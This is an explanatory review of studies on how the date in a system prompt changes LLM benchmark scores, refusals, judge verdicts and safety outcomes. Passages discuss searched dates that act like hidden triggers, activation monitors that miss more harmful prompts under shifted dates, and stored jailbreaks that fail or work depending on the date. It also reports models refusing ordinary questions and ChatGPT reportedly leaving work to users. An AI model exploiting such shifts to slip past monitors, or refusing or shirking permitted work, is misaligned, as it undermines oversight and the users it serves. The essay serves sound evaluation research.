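The loss of 6.2 points on 96 items is weak evidence that the date lowers accuracy. Ten answers switched between right and wrong, eight of them to wrong, and ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about once in nine attempts (2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.11, where 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get eight, nine and ten heads). With ten switches, the usual threshold of 0.05 requires a split of at least nine to one.

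Rerunning with the same date gave the same text, so the new date, not chance, caused all ten switches. The test checks whether the date would also lower the score on other questions of the same kind.

No plausible date changed scores significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Of 192 comparisons between the baseline and randomly chosen plausible dates, only two had p-values below 0.05 before correction, and one of those was a gain. The study's large, significant losses came only from dates found by a search algorithm, all of them outside 2024 to 2026.

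The score changes are about as large as random switching would produce on tests this small. At 6.6% churn, about six of 96 items switch. If each switch is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the average net change in either direction is just under two items, or 2.0 points. The observed median was 2.3 points.

The MMLU results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the cancellation is not wholly random. If Llama 3.1 8B had the same 6.3% churn on the full MMLU as in the smaller study, around 885 of the 14,042 answers would switch between two dates. Random cancellation would then leave an average net change of about 24 answers, or 0.17 points. The average difference worked out above was 0.6 points, more than three times as large. Higher churn can't easily explain this, since about three quarters of all the answers would have to switch. A given date seems to push many answers in the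 same direction. It might, for example, make the model slightly more likely to choose option A, which would help on close calls where A is right and hurt on others. A test of 96 items is far too small to detect an effect of this size.

The smaller study's null result rules out large losses in accuracy for most of the combinations tested, but it does not prove that ordinary dates have no effect. The larger study gives some reason to expect small losses and small gains.

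### Changed wording and judges' verdicts

Correctness is a coarse measure of the date's effect, because an answer can change a lot and still be right. In Zahran and colleagues' tests, moving the date by one day changed the text of the final answer on a median of 62% of items. Switching between two plausible dates changed it on a median of 75%.

Many evaluations score open-ended answers by asking another model which of two is better. To test whether the date affects these scores, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 pairs of answers that one model had written to the same IFEval prompt under two plausible dates, without saying which date went with which answer. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if it picked the same answer both times, which removes the effect of any bias toward the first answer.

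When the two answers differed, the judge picked a winner in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the answers. When only one answer passed IFEval's automatic check, that answer won at least 75% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner, so the judge was not choosing arbitrarily.

These percentages are much higher than the churn figures, but they measure something different. A judge can find some reason to prefer one of almost any two texts. In the control, the judge saw 12 pairs of identical answers and correctly named no winner. A better control would have kept the date fixed and compared answers that differed because of batch size. Without it, the result shows that changing the date alters answers enough for a judge to prefer one, but not that it does so more than other small changes.

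### Is the date worse than other disturbances?

The two studies disagree about whether the date matters more than batch size. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues concluded that it does, and that it also matters more than numerical precision (the number of digits the computer keeps in its calculations). In the other study, changing the date by one day had about the same effect as changing the batch size.

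Batch size can affect results because computers round numbers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that servers group users' requests and split the arithmetic across many processor cores. The grouping can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. These tiny differences can determine which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word. The paper cites experiments in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs, with random word choice switched off.

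Part of the disagreement probably comes from the answer format. In the multiple-choice tests of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the model answered with a single letter, so a rounding difference had only one chance to change the answer. In the other study, the models wrote their answers out, so a rounding difference could change any word. Batch size would then have as large an effect as the date, because either one can change a word, and that change can alter the rest of the answer.

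A year of dates gives far more chances for an extreme score than a handful of batch sizes, so comparing their standard deviations would be fairer than comparing their best-to-worst gaps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) used the standard deviation to measure the effects of hardware and precision, with twelve runtime configurations for each number format.

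The studies also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both Llama models, changing from one plausible date to another switched more items than changing the batch size did (8.0% versus 5.5%, and 6.3% versus 4.7%). In the other four models, the differences were small and went in both directions. The safest reading is that the date is at least as disruptive as batch size in some models and about equally disruptive in others.

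Other changes to the prompt affect benchmark results as much as the date does. Rewording the system prompt had an effect of similar size on Llama 3.1 8B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six wordings, including an empty prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and a longer description of an expert at multiple-choice questions. Changing a user location in the prompt also had an effect of similar size.

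Results for other models support the same conclusion. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model from Nvidia, compares three models under prompts that differ in wording, layout and answer format. It averages eight runs for each prompt, which removes much of the random variation, and gives the standard deviation between prompts. For gpt-oss 20B, this was 1.9 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For the other two models, it was between 0.3 and 0.6 on those tests. The 0.5-point change that the date produced in Llama 3.1 8B is within the range of these deviations.

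It would therefore be a mistake to treat the date as a special weakness of language models. Zahran and colleagues make this point about their own study, which varied only the date and the cutoff line in the opening text. The date differs from other parts of a system prompt because it changes by itself, whereas an evaluator who rewords a prompt knows it and would expect to have to report it.

### What nobody has tested in frontier models

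The largest model tested had 24 billion parameters in the smaller study and 120 billion in the year-long sweep. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 over a week, but they relied on the date OpenAI's server supplied. Neither study set the date by hand in a leading commercial model, so the evidence for those models comes from other changes to the prompt and is mixed.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 Law School Admission Test questions with no system prompt, with one that described an expert instructor and a method, and with one that demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. A statistical test confirmed that for both models any true difference between prompts was smaller than 2 points. This is the most reassuring result, because these prompts differed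 much more than two date lines do.

But a model that gets 98.8% right has only about a dozen wrong answers that could become right, and it is probably undecided on few questions. Ku's test could not establish the same stability for the two small models, which scored around 60%. A frontier model might behave more like them on questions it finds as hard as they found these. The totals would also hide any changes from right to wrong that were offset by changes from wrong to right.

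Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found larger score changes. They made harmless edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop each type of edit caused. For typos and other edits to words, that drop averaged 9.3 points for GPT-5 and 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Like the best-to-worst gaps above, these figures are worst cases, and GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. Unlike a date line, a typo also damages the question.

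The closest match to a date line that was tested is padding, which adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt without changing the question. Padding lowered GPT-5's score by 0.8 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.9 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6. If a date behaves like padding, frontier models' scores should change much less than those of the small models in the date studies. This is a guess from one comparison, and a date, unlike padding, carries meaning.

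Even a strong model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator presents the question. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks whose prompts contained worked examples, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all five. A simpler prompt without the examples raised GPT-5.4's score to 93% on one task. Replacing a prompt's whole format is a much bigger change than replacing a date, so this result is little evidence of how large a date effect would be.

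No one has measured how often frontier models' answers change with the date, or how a date affects long agent tasks. All the tests in the two date studies end after one answer. In a longer task, an early difference might persist through hundreds of steps, or the agent might correct a mistake when its code fails.

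## How the setup can produce a misleading date effect

When two runs with different dates give different results, the server may also have changed between them. The model may have reacted to the characters in the date line rather than to the season or year they stand for, or it may have reacted to the date only because of another line in the prompt. Each of the three cases below left at least one of these possibilities open.

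### The "winter break" of December 2023

In November 2023, users began to complain that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving short answers or explaining how to do a job instead of doing it. According to Science Times (2023), one user who asked for help the day after Thanksgiving got a reply that left the remaining data for the user to fill in. On 8 December, OpenAI posted that it had heard the complaints, had not updated the model since 11 November, and had not intended the change.

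Some users suspected that a December date in the prompt led the model to imitate a pattern it had learned from its training text, in which people slow down in December and put off big projects until the new year.

Rob Lynch tested the theory through the API and described the test in a post of 11 December (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same task each time, writing machine-learning code without libraries. One system prompt gave the date as May and the other as December, and he collected 477 answers with each. The May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, or 4.9% fewer. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the individual values, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

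These figures are enough to work out how much the answers varied. For a p-value that small, the gap of 212 characters must be about 5.2 times its standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone). The standard error was therefore about 41 characters, and the standard deviation of the answers was about 630 characters. The effect was 212/630, or 0.34 standard deviations.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, posted the next day that he still could not reproduce the result "at N=240". He had also found that the lengths did not follow a bell curve, which he argued made the t-test invalid. Van der Watt (2023) reported in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and again found no difference.

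How much a failed replication proves depends on its power, the probability that it would detect a real effect. With n answers per month, an effect of Lynch's size should produce a gap of about 0.34 × √(n/2) standard errors, and 1.96 is enough for significance. Arawjo did not specify whether he had 240 answers for each month or 240 in total. *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, Ximalaya Technology Team's summary of the debate, describes a smaller attempt in which an unnamed user of ChainForge, a tool for testing prompts, collected 80 answers per month and got a p-value of about 0.089. Arawjo's "still" implies an earlier try, so this smaller attempt may have been his.

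| Replication | Answers per month | Power to detect Lynch's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arawjo, if he had 240 for each month | 240 | 96% |
| Arawjo, if he had 240 in total | 120 | 74% |
| ChainForge user | 80 | 57% |

These powers are for a t-test, but the test Arawjo switched to should have similar power. His null result was over 20 times as likely without an effect of Lynch's size as with one if he had 240 answers for each month, but less than four times as likely if he had 240 in total. The ChainForge result is almost no evidence either way.

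Arawjo's objection to the t-test is weaker than his failed replication. A t-test compares averages, and the average of 477 answers closely follows a bell curve even when individual answers don't, unless a few of them are enormous. The objection is therefore not enough to attribute a p-value of about one in four million to chance.

Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". If he meant random variation among the answers, Lynch's p-value makes that very unlikely. But Lynch used only one date line for May and one for December, and the p-value doesn't account for the chance that any small edit to a prompt can make a model's answers a little longer or shorter.

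Suppose an evaluator collects n answers per month and spreads them over k different date lines. Then

variance of the gap = 2σₐ²/n + 2σ_d²/k

where σₐ is the spread of answers to one prompt, and σ_d is the spread of the average length across date lines from the same month. Lynch had n = 477 and k = 1. Collecting more answers shrinks only the first term, so with one date line per month the second term stays the same even after a million answers.

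Nobody has measured σ_d for GPT-4 Turbo. If it were 150 characters, or 3.5% of a typical answer, answer lengths under two date lines would differ by 212 characters or more about a third of the time, even without a seasonal effect. That value is hypothetical but plausible. When Zahran and colleagues switched between two ordinary dates, the length of an answer changed by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on which of their six models they tested. Those changes go in both directions, so they partly cancel when averaged over many questions. Lynch used only one question, so the result did not benefit from this averaging.

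Lynch's experiment was therefore good evidence that two particular prompts produced answers of different lengths on one task, but it could not show that the season was the cause. Arawjo did not find the gap, which suggests that even the difference in length depended on some detail of Lynch's setup.

A seasonal effect in the API would still not have explained the complaints about ChatGPT. Lynch's short prompts did not reproduce the app's system prompt, which had its own instructions and tools, and either could change how the model responds to a date. A 5% drop in length is also too small to account for answers that left the work to the user, and the complaints began in November, too early for a winter break effect. OpenAI said that it had updated the model on 11 November, and that separate training runs can produce models with noticeably different refusal behavior, even from the same data.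 The update is the simpler explanation, although OpenAI never confirmed that it was the cause. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the winter break hypothesis "not proven" at the time, and it is still unproven.

### A week of GPT-5.1

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 under OpenAI's live date from 3 to 9 December 2025. They switched off the model's reasoning and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They ran MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge twice each on every date, for a total of 42 runs. The two runs on each date always agreed, but GPQA scores differed by up to 4 points between dates, or about eight questions. They concluded that the variation came from the date.

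The agreement within each day does not rule out a change to the server overnight. Each date was tested on only one day, so anything else specific to that day affected only that date's scores. For example, 3 December was the only Wednesday in the test.

GPT-5.1's score moved more in one week than the open models' results would suggest. Across all of 2024, the nine open models had an average gap of 3.8 points on GPQA between their best and worst dates. If scores follow a bell curve, seven dates should span a little less than half the range of a full year, so a typical open model would show a gap of about 1.7 points in a week. The most sensitive one, GPT-OSS 120B, would show about 2.8. Either GPT-5.1 is unusually sensitive to the date, the gap that week was unusually large by chance, or something besides the date changed.

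Providers sometimes change what they serve without announcing it. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used the consumer apps to have five chatbot configurations score the same policies twice a day for 30 days. On five days between 15 and 21 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. At one effort setting, it scored 14% of presidential actions as zero, compared with 2.5% or less on other days. Its usual behavior returned on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed, and the model reported the same knowledge cutoff throughout.

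Claude Sonnet 5 also changed for six days that month. Only on those days, it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its comments were about 16% longer. It returned to January and its usual style for one day in the middle of this period. Someone who had tested either model only that week might easily have attributed the change to the live date. A second run immediately after the first would probably have reached the same version of the model and produced results that agreed with the first, as the GPT-5.1 pairs did.

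Vasilyev used apps, where the provider chooses which model version runs under a given name. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues requested one named version through the API, which should be more stable. But Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, found that performance varied there too. They sent the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for nearly three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and made the score swing by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A date line can't explain changes from one hour to the next. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that busy servers may switch to cheaper, compressed versions of a model, but they couldn't observe the servers.

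That result has weaknesses because it comes from one problem, and one of the rhythms had a period of 31 hours where the theory predicted 28. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) provides contrary evidence, since GPT-4.1's average results stayed fairly stable over five days that included a weekend, even though the API responded faster on the weekend. Hourly changes in server behavior are also hard to reconcile with the identical scores in every GPT-5.1 pair, unless each pair ran at nearly the same time.

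The date probably caused some of the 4-point variation in GPT-5.1's scores, but how much is unknown. An evaluator could find out by running GPQA shortly before and shortly after the server's date changes, on several nights. The date would then differ between the two runs while the server stayed nearly the same. Pairs of runs an hour apart on the same date would serve as the control.

### Searched dates that look like triggers

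In the third case the researchers had complete control of the prompt, so the date, alone or together with the rest of the prompt, certainly caused the losses. What remains open is why. The search by Zahran and colleagues covered about 3.7 million date strings, including impossible ones such as 31 February, and looked for the date d that most increased

D(d) = Σₜ wₜ · KL(Pₜ(baseline) ‖ Pₜ(d))

Here Pₜ is the model's set of probabilities for the word at position t of its answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The weights wₜ decrease as t increases, so the earliest words count most.

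The search used 32 questions per benchmark. The researchers then chose the date with the highest D, ignoring accuracy. They also chose, from the dates the search had visited, the one that lowered accuracy most on 32 further questions. They scored both choices on 96 separate questions. Five accuracy losses, all in Llama models, remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Model and benchmark | Searched date | Loss in points | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
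|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 17 Jan 3846 | 36.5 | 36 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 28 Sep 1963 | 20.8 | 24 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 1 Jul 1963 | 18.8 | 23 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 25 Feb 1941 | 18.8 | 19 | 1 |

An auditor looking for hidden behavior in these models would have good reason to suspect a trigger. The answers change in one direction, whereas ordinary dates produce both gains and losses, and the model's behavior shifts recognizably to refusing. Refusals made up 33 of the 36 answers that Llama 3.1 8B lost under the 3846 date and 21 of the 29 it lost under the 1342 date, and it refused nothing under the baseline date. The effect also carries over to other questions, since the 3846 date, which was found by a search on MMLU, lowered the same model's GSM8K score by 16.7 points.

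Nobody planted a trigger in this study, and several findings are evidence against an accidental one. A prompt dated 1941 contradicts the December 2023 cutoff in the Llama template, so the researchers edited the cutoff line for Llama 3.2 3B and kept the date from the search.

| Cutoff line in the prompt | Loss on MMLU, 25 Feb 1941 | Loss on IFEval, 28 Sep 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
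| Removed | 7.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 points | 12.5 points |

Whether the date comes before the cutoff explains only part of the loss. Most of the loss disappears with a cutoff in 1900, which both dates follow. But a cutoff in the year 3000, which puts both dates before it, also removed 61% of the loss on MMLU and 40% on IFEval. These are single estimates from 96 questions each, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the cutoff line clearly affects the result.

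When only the year varied and the day stayed at 14 July, Llama 3.1 8B lost at most 5.2 points on either MMLU or GSM8K. With the date set to 14 July 3846, it scored slightly higher on MMLU than with the baseline date, although it had lost 36.5 points with 17 January of the same year. This alone doesn't rule out a planted trigger, which could be one exact string. It is harder to explain why a single trigger would be activated by separate dates in 1342, 1620 and 3846 but not by the years around them.

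Llama 3.2 3B's scores come closer to varying consistently with the year. When the prompt gave the date as 14 July, its IFEval score fell by 5 to 21 points for years from 1800 to 1990 and recovered by 2000. MMLU showed no such pattern. Only 1941 and 1950 stood out among the roughly 52 years tested, about as many as chance would produce. The day also affected the score, since MMLU accuracy fell by 19.8 points for 1 July 1963 and by 5.2 for 14 July 1963.

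The other four models showed no significant loss, even though their templates also print a cutoff and the search gave them dates before that cutoff. The largest loss was 15.6 points for gpt-oss 20B on IFEval, again mostly from missing final answers. With the dates chosen without regard to accuracy, these models improved in 10 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, got worse in five and stayed the same in one. In 13 of the 16, the 95% confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 5.2 points.

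Strange dates can also affect the other models. On a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, Mistral Small refused 12% under its baseline date and 24% under a date in 1941. However, only the Llama models refused ordinary test questions.

Most likely, these two models have learned to decline when the date in the prompt seems wrong, and the search found the strings that trigger this most strongly. The 36.5-point drop in accuracy with a date in 3846 comes from one model, with one template, on one day of that year. An evaluator is also very unlikely to use such a date by accident. A computer with a broken clock might send 1 January 1970, but on the four benchmarks that date had no more effect than a random one.

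### Checks that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| The server changed between runs | Repeating one date at different times changes results as much as changing the date does |
| The model reacts to the characters in the date line | Dates within one condition differ as much as dates from different conditions, and other harmless edits have effects of similar size |
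| The model reacts to the season or year | Dates in one condition differ from those in the other in a consistent direction |
| The date matters only alongside another part of the prompt | The effect shrinks when that part changes and the date stays the same |
| The model has a date trigger | Dates that meet the condition change its behavior in the same way, and near misses do not |

Testing several dates per condition makes it less likely that chance alone will separate the conditions completely. For the winter break hypothesis, the conditions are May and December. Suppose an evaluator tests four dates from each month, and all four December dates give shorter answers than all four May dates. There are 70 ways to divide eight dates into two groups of four, and two of them produce a complete separation, one in each direction. The probability of a complete separation by chance is therefore 2/70,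 or about 0.03. With three dates per month it is 2/20, or 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With one date per month, a complete separation is certain unless the averages tie.

Lynch could have spread his 477 answers for each month over nine dates, with 53 answers per date, without paying for more answers. He would still have needed dates from other months, because every December date contains the same word or the same "12", and a model that reacted to those characters would look like one that reacted to the season. If winter is the cause, dates in January should shorten the answers too.

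A same-date rerun has to differ from the first run in everything that normally differs between days, apart from the date. In Vasilyev's study, each chatbot's answers on consecutive days differed more than its two sets of answers on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Vasilyev thinks the most likely cause was the order of the list of policies, rather than the day itself, because he shuffled the list every night and used the same order for both runs on a day. Alternating between the two dates during a run, instead of finishing one before starting the other, also protects against a server change halfway through. Lynch did not report the order in which he sent his requests.

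**Other harmless edits.** If changing the date changes a result by 5%, the evaluator needs to know how much an unrelated edit of similar length would change it. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that shuffling the answer options changed accuracy almost as much as changing the date did. For the winter break test, a suitable edit would be to add a line that names a city and try several different cities.

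The same date can have a different effect when the setup changes, as in the cutoff-line tests or when the model answers in a different way. Zahran and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with the 1941 date, but used a prompt that asked for the answer letter directly and scored the probability of each letter instead of a written answer. The drop in accuracy shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2. Llama 3.2 3B still mostly gave the right option the highest probability, so the date had made it refuse questions without making it much worse at them. An evaluator who reported only the first figure would have overstated the harm to the model's knowledge more than threefold.

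## How the setup can hide a real date effect

An evaluator can also wrongly conclude that the date has no effect. In the simplest cases, the dependence is legitimate, meaning that the right answer changes over time, but the test leaves out what the model needs to answer correctly.

### Who is president?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the app's system prompt stated that Donald Trump was president of the United States and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president, given its training cutoff and the presence in its training data of his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line in April for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

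Anthropic does not apply the app's prompt updates to the API, so the same model would have named Trump in the app but probably given a denial in a bare API test. This is an inference from the reason for the prompt line, since Willison doesn't report a side-by-side test.

A date line alone might not have fixed the API answer. A model given the date "February 2026" can infer that an election has taken place, but it can't infer the winner from the date. The presidency line supplied the winner, but it could also have hidden a date effect. With that line in the prompt, the model would presumably name Trump whether the date was in 2024 or 2026, so an evaluator who varied only the date would find no change.

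In August, Willison (2026) recorded a similar notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. These events came after the model's training data ended, so the notice is its only source of information about them. In an API test without the notice, the model would have no information about the suspension, whatever date the evaluator supplied.

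Models can use a date when they have the relevant knowledge. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and Mikolov, 2024) found that Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for sentences naming Biden or Trump as president shifted with the stated date, in line with their terms in office.

### No date, or only one

A model can still assume a particular year when the prompt leaves out the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues asked models what year it was without giving them a date. Models trained to follow instructions answered with a year within one year of the end of the data used for that training. A test without a date line therefore shows roughly how a model behaves when it assumes that year. If the model would behave differently in 2026, the test can miss the difference.

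Whether a date effect shows up also depends on which outcome is measured. The same researchers put a target year in the system prompt and found that the model stated that year 94.6% of the time. They also inferred a year from the model's verb tense, by checking whether it continued phrases like "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will". The system prompt moved that year to the target only 1.7% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at verb tense would conclude that the model had ignored the date.

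Testing only one fixed date has a different weakness, because the results don't show how other dates would affect the output. Zahran and colleagues reported that the year accounted for 83–95% of the variation in how strongly different dates shifted Mistral Small's output, so comparing dates from a single year would have missed most of that variation. For the two Llama models, the month mattered more, so comparing the same month in different years would have missed much of their variation.

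Checking the fixed date on one benchmark doesn't solve this, because a date that gives a typical score on MMLU may give an unusual one on GPQA. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same model's scores on two datasets, the two scores for a given date were both above or both below their yearly averages only 51% of the time, which is what chance would produce.

Suppose a behavior appears on a share q of the dates in some range, and the evaluator tests k dates chosen at random. The probability that all of them miss it is

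(1 − q)ᵏ

About half the time, eight random dates would miss a behavior that appears in only one month of the year. To be 95% sure of catching a behavior that appears on 5% of dates, the evaluator would need 59 random dates. But if a behavior starts on a certain day and then continues, one date near the end of the range would catch it more reliably than many random ones. The range should also extend past the day of the test, because people will go on using the model after that.

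### A date that never reaches the model

Suppose an evaluator tests Granite on eight days and includes the system message "answer with a single letter". Because that message removes the template's date, the evaluator sends the same prompt eight times. The scores will be stable, and the evaluator may report that Granite is insensitive to the date. The same happens with Llama 3.1 if the calling software leaves the template's fallback date in place.

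If dozens of long answers match character for character under two dates, the date probably never reached the model. In the tests by Zahran and colleagues, even Mistral, the most stable model, changed the text of its final answer in 38% of comparisons between two plausible dates. Matching one-letter answers don't suggest this problem, since they usually stay the same even when the date reaches the model.

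Reading the rendered prompt is safer. For their refusal tests, Zahran and colleagues supplied no system message and confirmed that every prompt contained the intended date.

An evaluator can also add questions whose correct answers change over time, to check that the model responds to the date at all. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes 675 such questions, for example who is president of the United States. It varies a pretend knowledge cutoff in the system prompt, not the current date, so an evaluator would have to adapt the questions.

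### Errors that cancel

Gains and losses can cancel out in a refusal rate or an error rate, such as a safety monitor's, just as they do in a benchmark score.

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals as the model processes a prompt and flags the prompt if it looks harmful. Zahran and colleagues trained such monitors on Llama 3.2 3B with the same date in every prompt, and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign validation prompts. They then changed the date but kept the threshold. At the eight plausible dates that shifted the model's outputs most, the monitors missed 3.7–4.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.4% at the training date. The monitors also flagged fewer benign prompts, much as they would have with a higher threshold.

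Converting these rates into numbers of prompts shows how a single error rate would have hidden the change.

| Monitor errors | Training date | Eight plausible dates |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts flagged, out of 1,202 | 12 | 7 |
| Harmful prompts missed, out of 346 | 8 | 13 to 15 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 to 22 |

On these prompts, overall accuracy stays close to 98.7%, even though the monitors miss more than half as many harmful prompts again.

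The evidence for the increase in misses has some weaknesses. The figures are averages over monitors that read the deeper half of the model's layers, and the researchers chose that half after seeing the results. The eight dates behind it also fall in two small parts of the calendar, so they are not eight independent confirmations. At the study's baseline date and eight randomly chosen plausible dates, the monitors missed 1.4–2.6%, about the same as at the training date.

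Averaging over different kinds of behavior can also hide a date effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained models on harmful advice to see which tests would detect the damage. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior didn't change, although two of them clearly shifted. Date tests should therefore report refusals, wrong answers and missing answers separately.

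Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, can also hide an effect. Suppose a model makes a single choice between answering and refusing a request, and a date raises the probability of refusal from 10% to 40%. At temperature zero, the model answers in both cases and the test shows no difference. In an app that picks words partly at random, the model would refuse four times as often with the date as without it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because it can change the average score. Evaluators who can read the model's probabilities should compare those, since they would show the shift.

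### Attacks that worked once

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Zahran and colleagues took 786 stored jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B under one date. When they reran all 786 with the same date, every response was identical to the original, so any failure under a new date was due to the date.

Between 68% and 85% of the jailbreaks still worked on each of eight random plausible dates. Over half (54%) failed on at least one date, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. If every jailbreak had been equally likely to fail on each date, at least 73% would have failed at least once, even at the highest success rate of 85%. The failures were therefore concentrated among the more fragile jailbreaks, and nearly half worked on every date.

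The researchers kept only prompts that had succeeded under the original date, so the success rate started at 100% and could not rise on the new dates. The lower rates therefore don't mean that the model was safer on those dates. An invented example with 1,000 attack prompts shows the effect of this selection.

| Type of prompt | Number | Work on date 1 and are stored | Stored prompts that work on date 2 | Discarded prompts that work on date 2 |
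|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on every date | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Works on half of all dates | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Never works | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 50 |

The stored set loses 17% of its successes on the second date, but the model is as vulnerable as before, because 300 of the 1,000 prompts work on each date. The 50 new successes are among the prompts that the evaluator discarded. Testing on one date also understates how many prompts can work at all, because it finds only 300 of the 400 that work on at least one date.

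Zahran and colleagues show that the date changes which jailbreaks work on this model. They did not rerun failed attacks, so their study can't show whether the date changes the overall success rate.

Changing the batch size can break stored jailbreaks, as changing the date can. In a pilot with 32 stored jailbreaks, nine (28%) failed when the batch size went from 1 to 4. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 16% to 45%, but it appears to be in the same range as the effect of the date.

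Selecting prompts that worked once matters most when many of them barely worked. Someone who tries many variants of an attack and keeps the ones that succeed will collect many such prompts. Kaplan saw a similar drop with a different kind of selection. The preliminary run showed a fall of about 18 points in one kind of behavior, but when he wrote new questions for it, the fall shrank to 12 points. He notes that some shrinkage is expected when researchers pick an effect because it looked large.

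The refusal tests used prompts that nobody had chosen based on how models responded to them on one date. Zahran and colleagues gave six models 100 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, and no plausible date significantly changed any model's refusal rate. Of the safe requests that the four models without written reasoning answered at the baseline date, 97–100% also got an answer at every other plausible date. This figure involves some selection because it counts only requests the model had already answered once, but few of those requests were close to the line between answering and refusing.

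The reasoning model gpt-oss was much less consistent. It refused only 8–12% of safe requests at each plausible date, but of the safe requests it answered at baseline, it answered just 49% at every plausible date. Most of the changes happened because its reasoning never reached a final answer, which a refusal rate doesn't count. Many of the changes would probably have occurred without a new date, since grouping the requests into different batches also changed its outcomes.

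### What a null result can show

Llama 3.2 3B refused 6 of the 100 safe requests at baseline and at most 9 at any plausible date. The change was not significant, but a considerably larger one wouldn't have been either. If the model had refused five more requests and answered all the others as before, the paired test would give

p = 2/2⁵ = 0.06

So an increase from 6% to 11% would also have counted as "no significant change". With the study's correction for testing 16 dates against the baseline, even an increase to 15% would not have been significant.

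The model answered 94 safe requests at baseline and refused three of them on at least one other plausible date. With 95% confidence, that rules out a rate of such refusals above about 8% for similar requests and the same dates. Mistral answered all 88 of its requests again at every plausible date, so its limit is about 3%. The test could also detect large changes, since some dates far outside the plausible range raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 9% to as much as 31%.

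For a benchmark with n items and churn c, a standard approximation gives the smallest change in score that a test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(c/n)

The following figures use the median churn of 6.6% between two plausible dates.

| Items | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| 96 (each benchmark in Zahran and colleagues) | 7.3 points |
| 198 (GPQA) | 5.1 points |
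| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 2.0 points |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 0.6 points |

With 96 items, the smallest change the test can reliably detect is larger than the share of items whose results switched. Even if every switch were a loss, the test would reach significance only about 60% of the time. Kaplan found similar limits for a test on 35 harmful requests, which could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

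More questions help, but asking the same 96 questions on eight dates does not give 768 independent observations, because a question that is a close call on one date is likely to be a close call on the others. Miller recommends standard errors that account for related questions, and found that ignoring this can make a result look three times as precise as it is.

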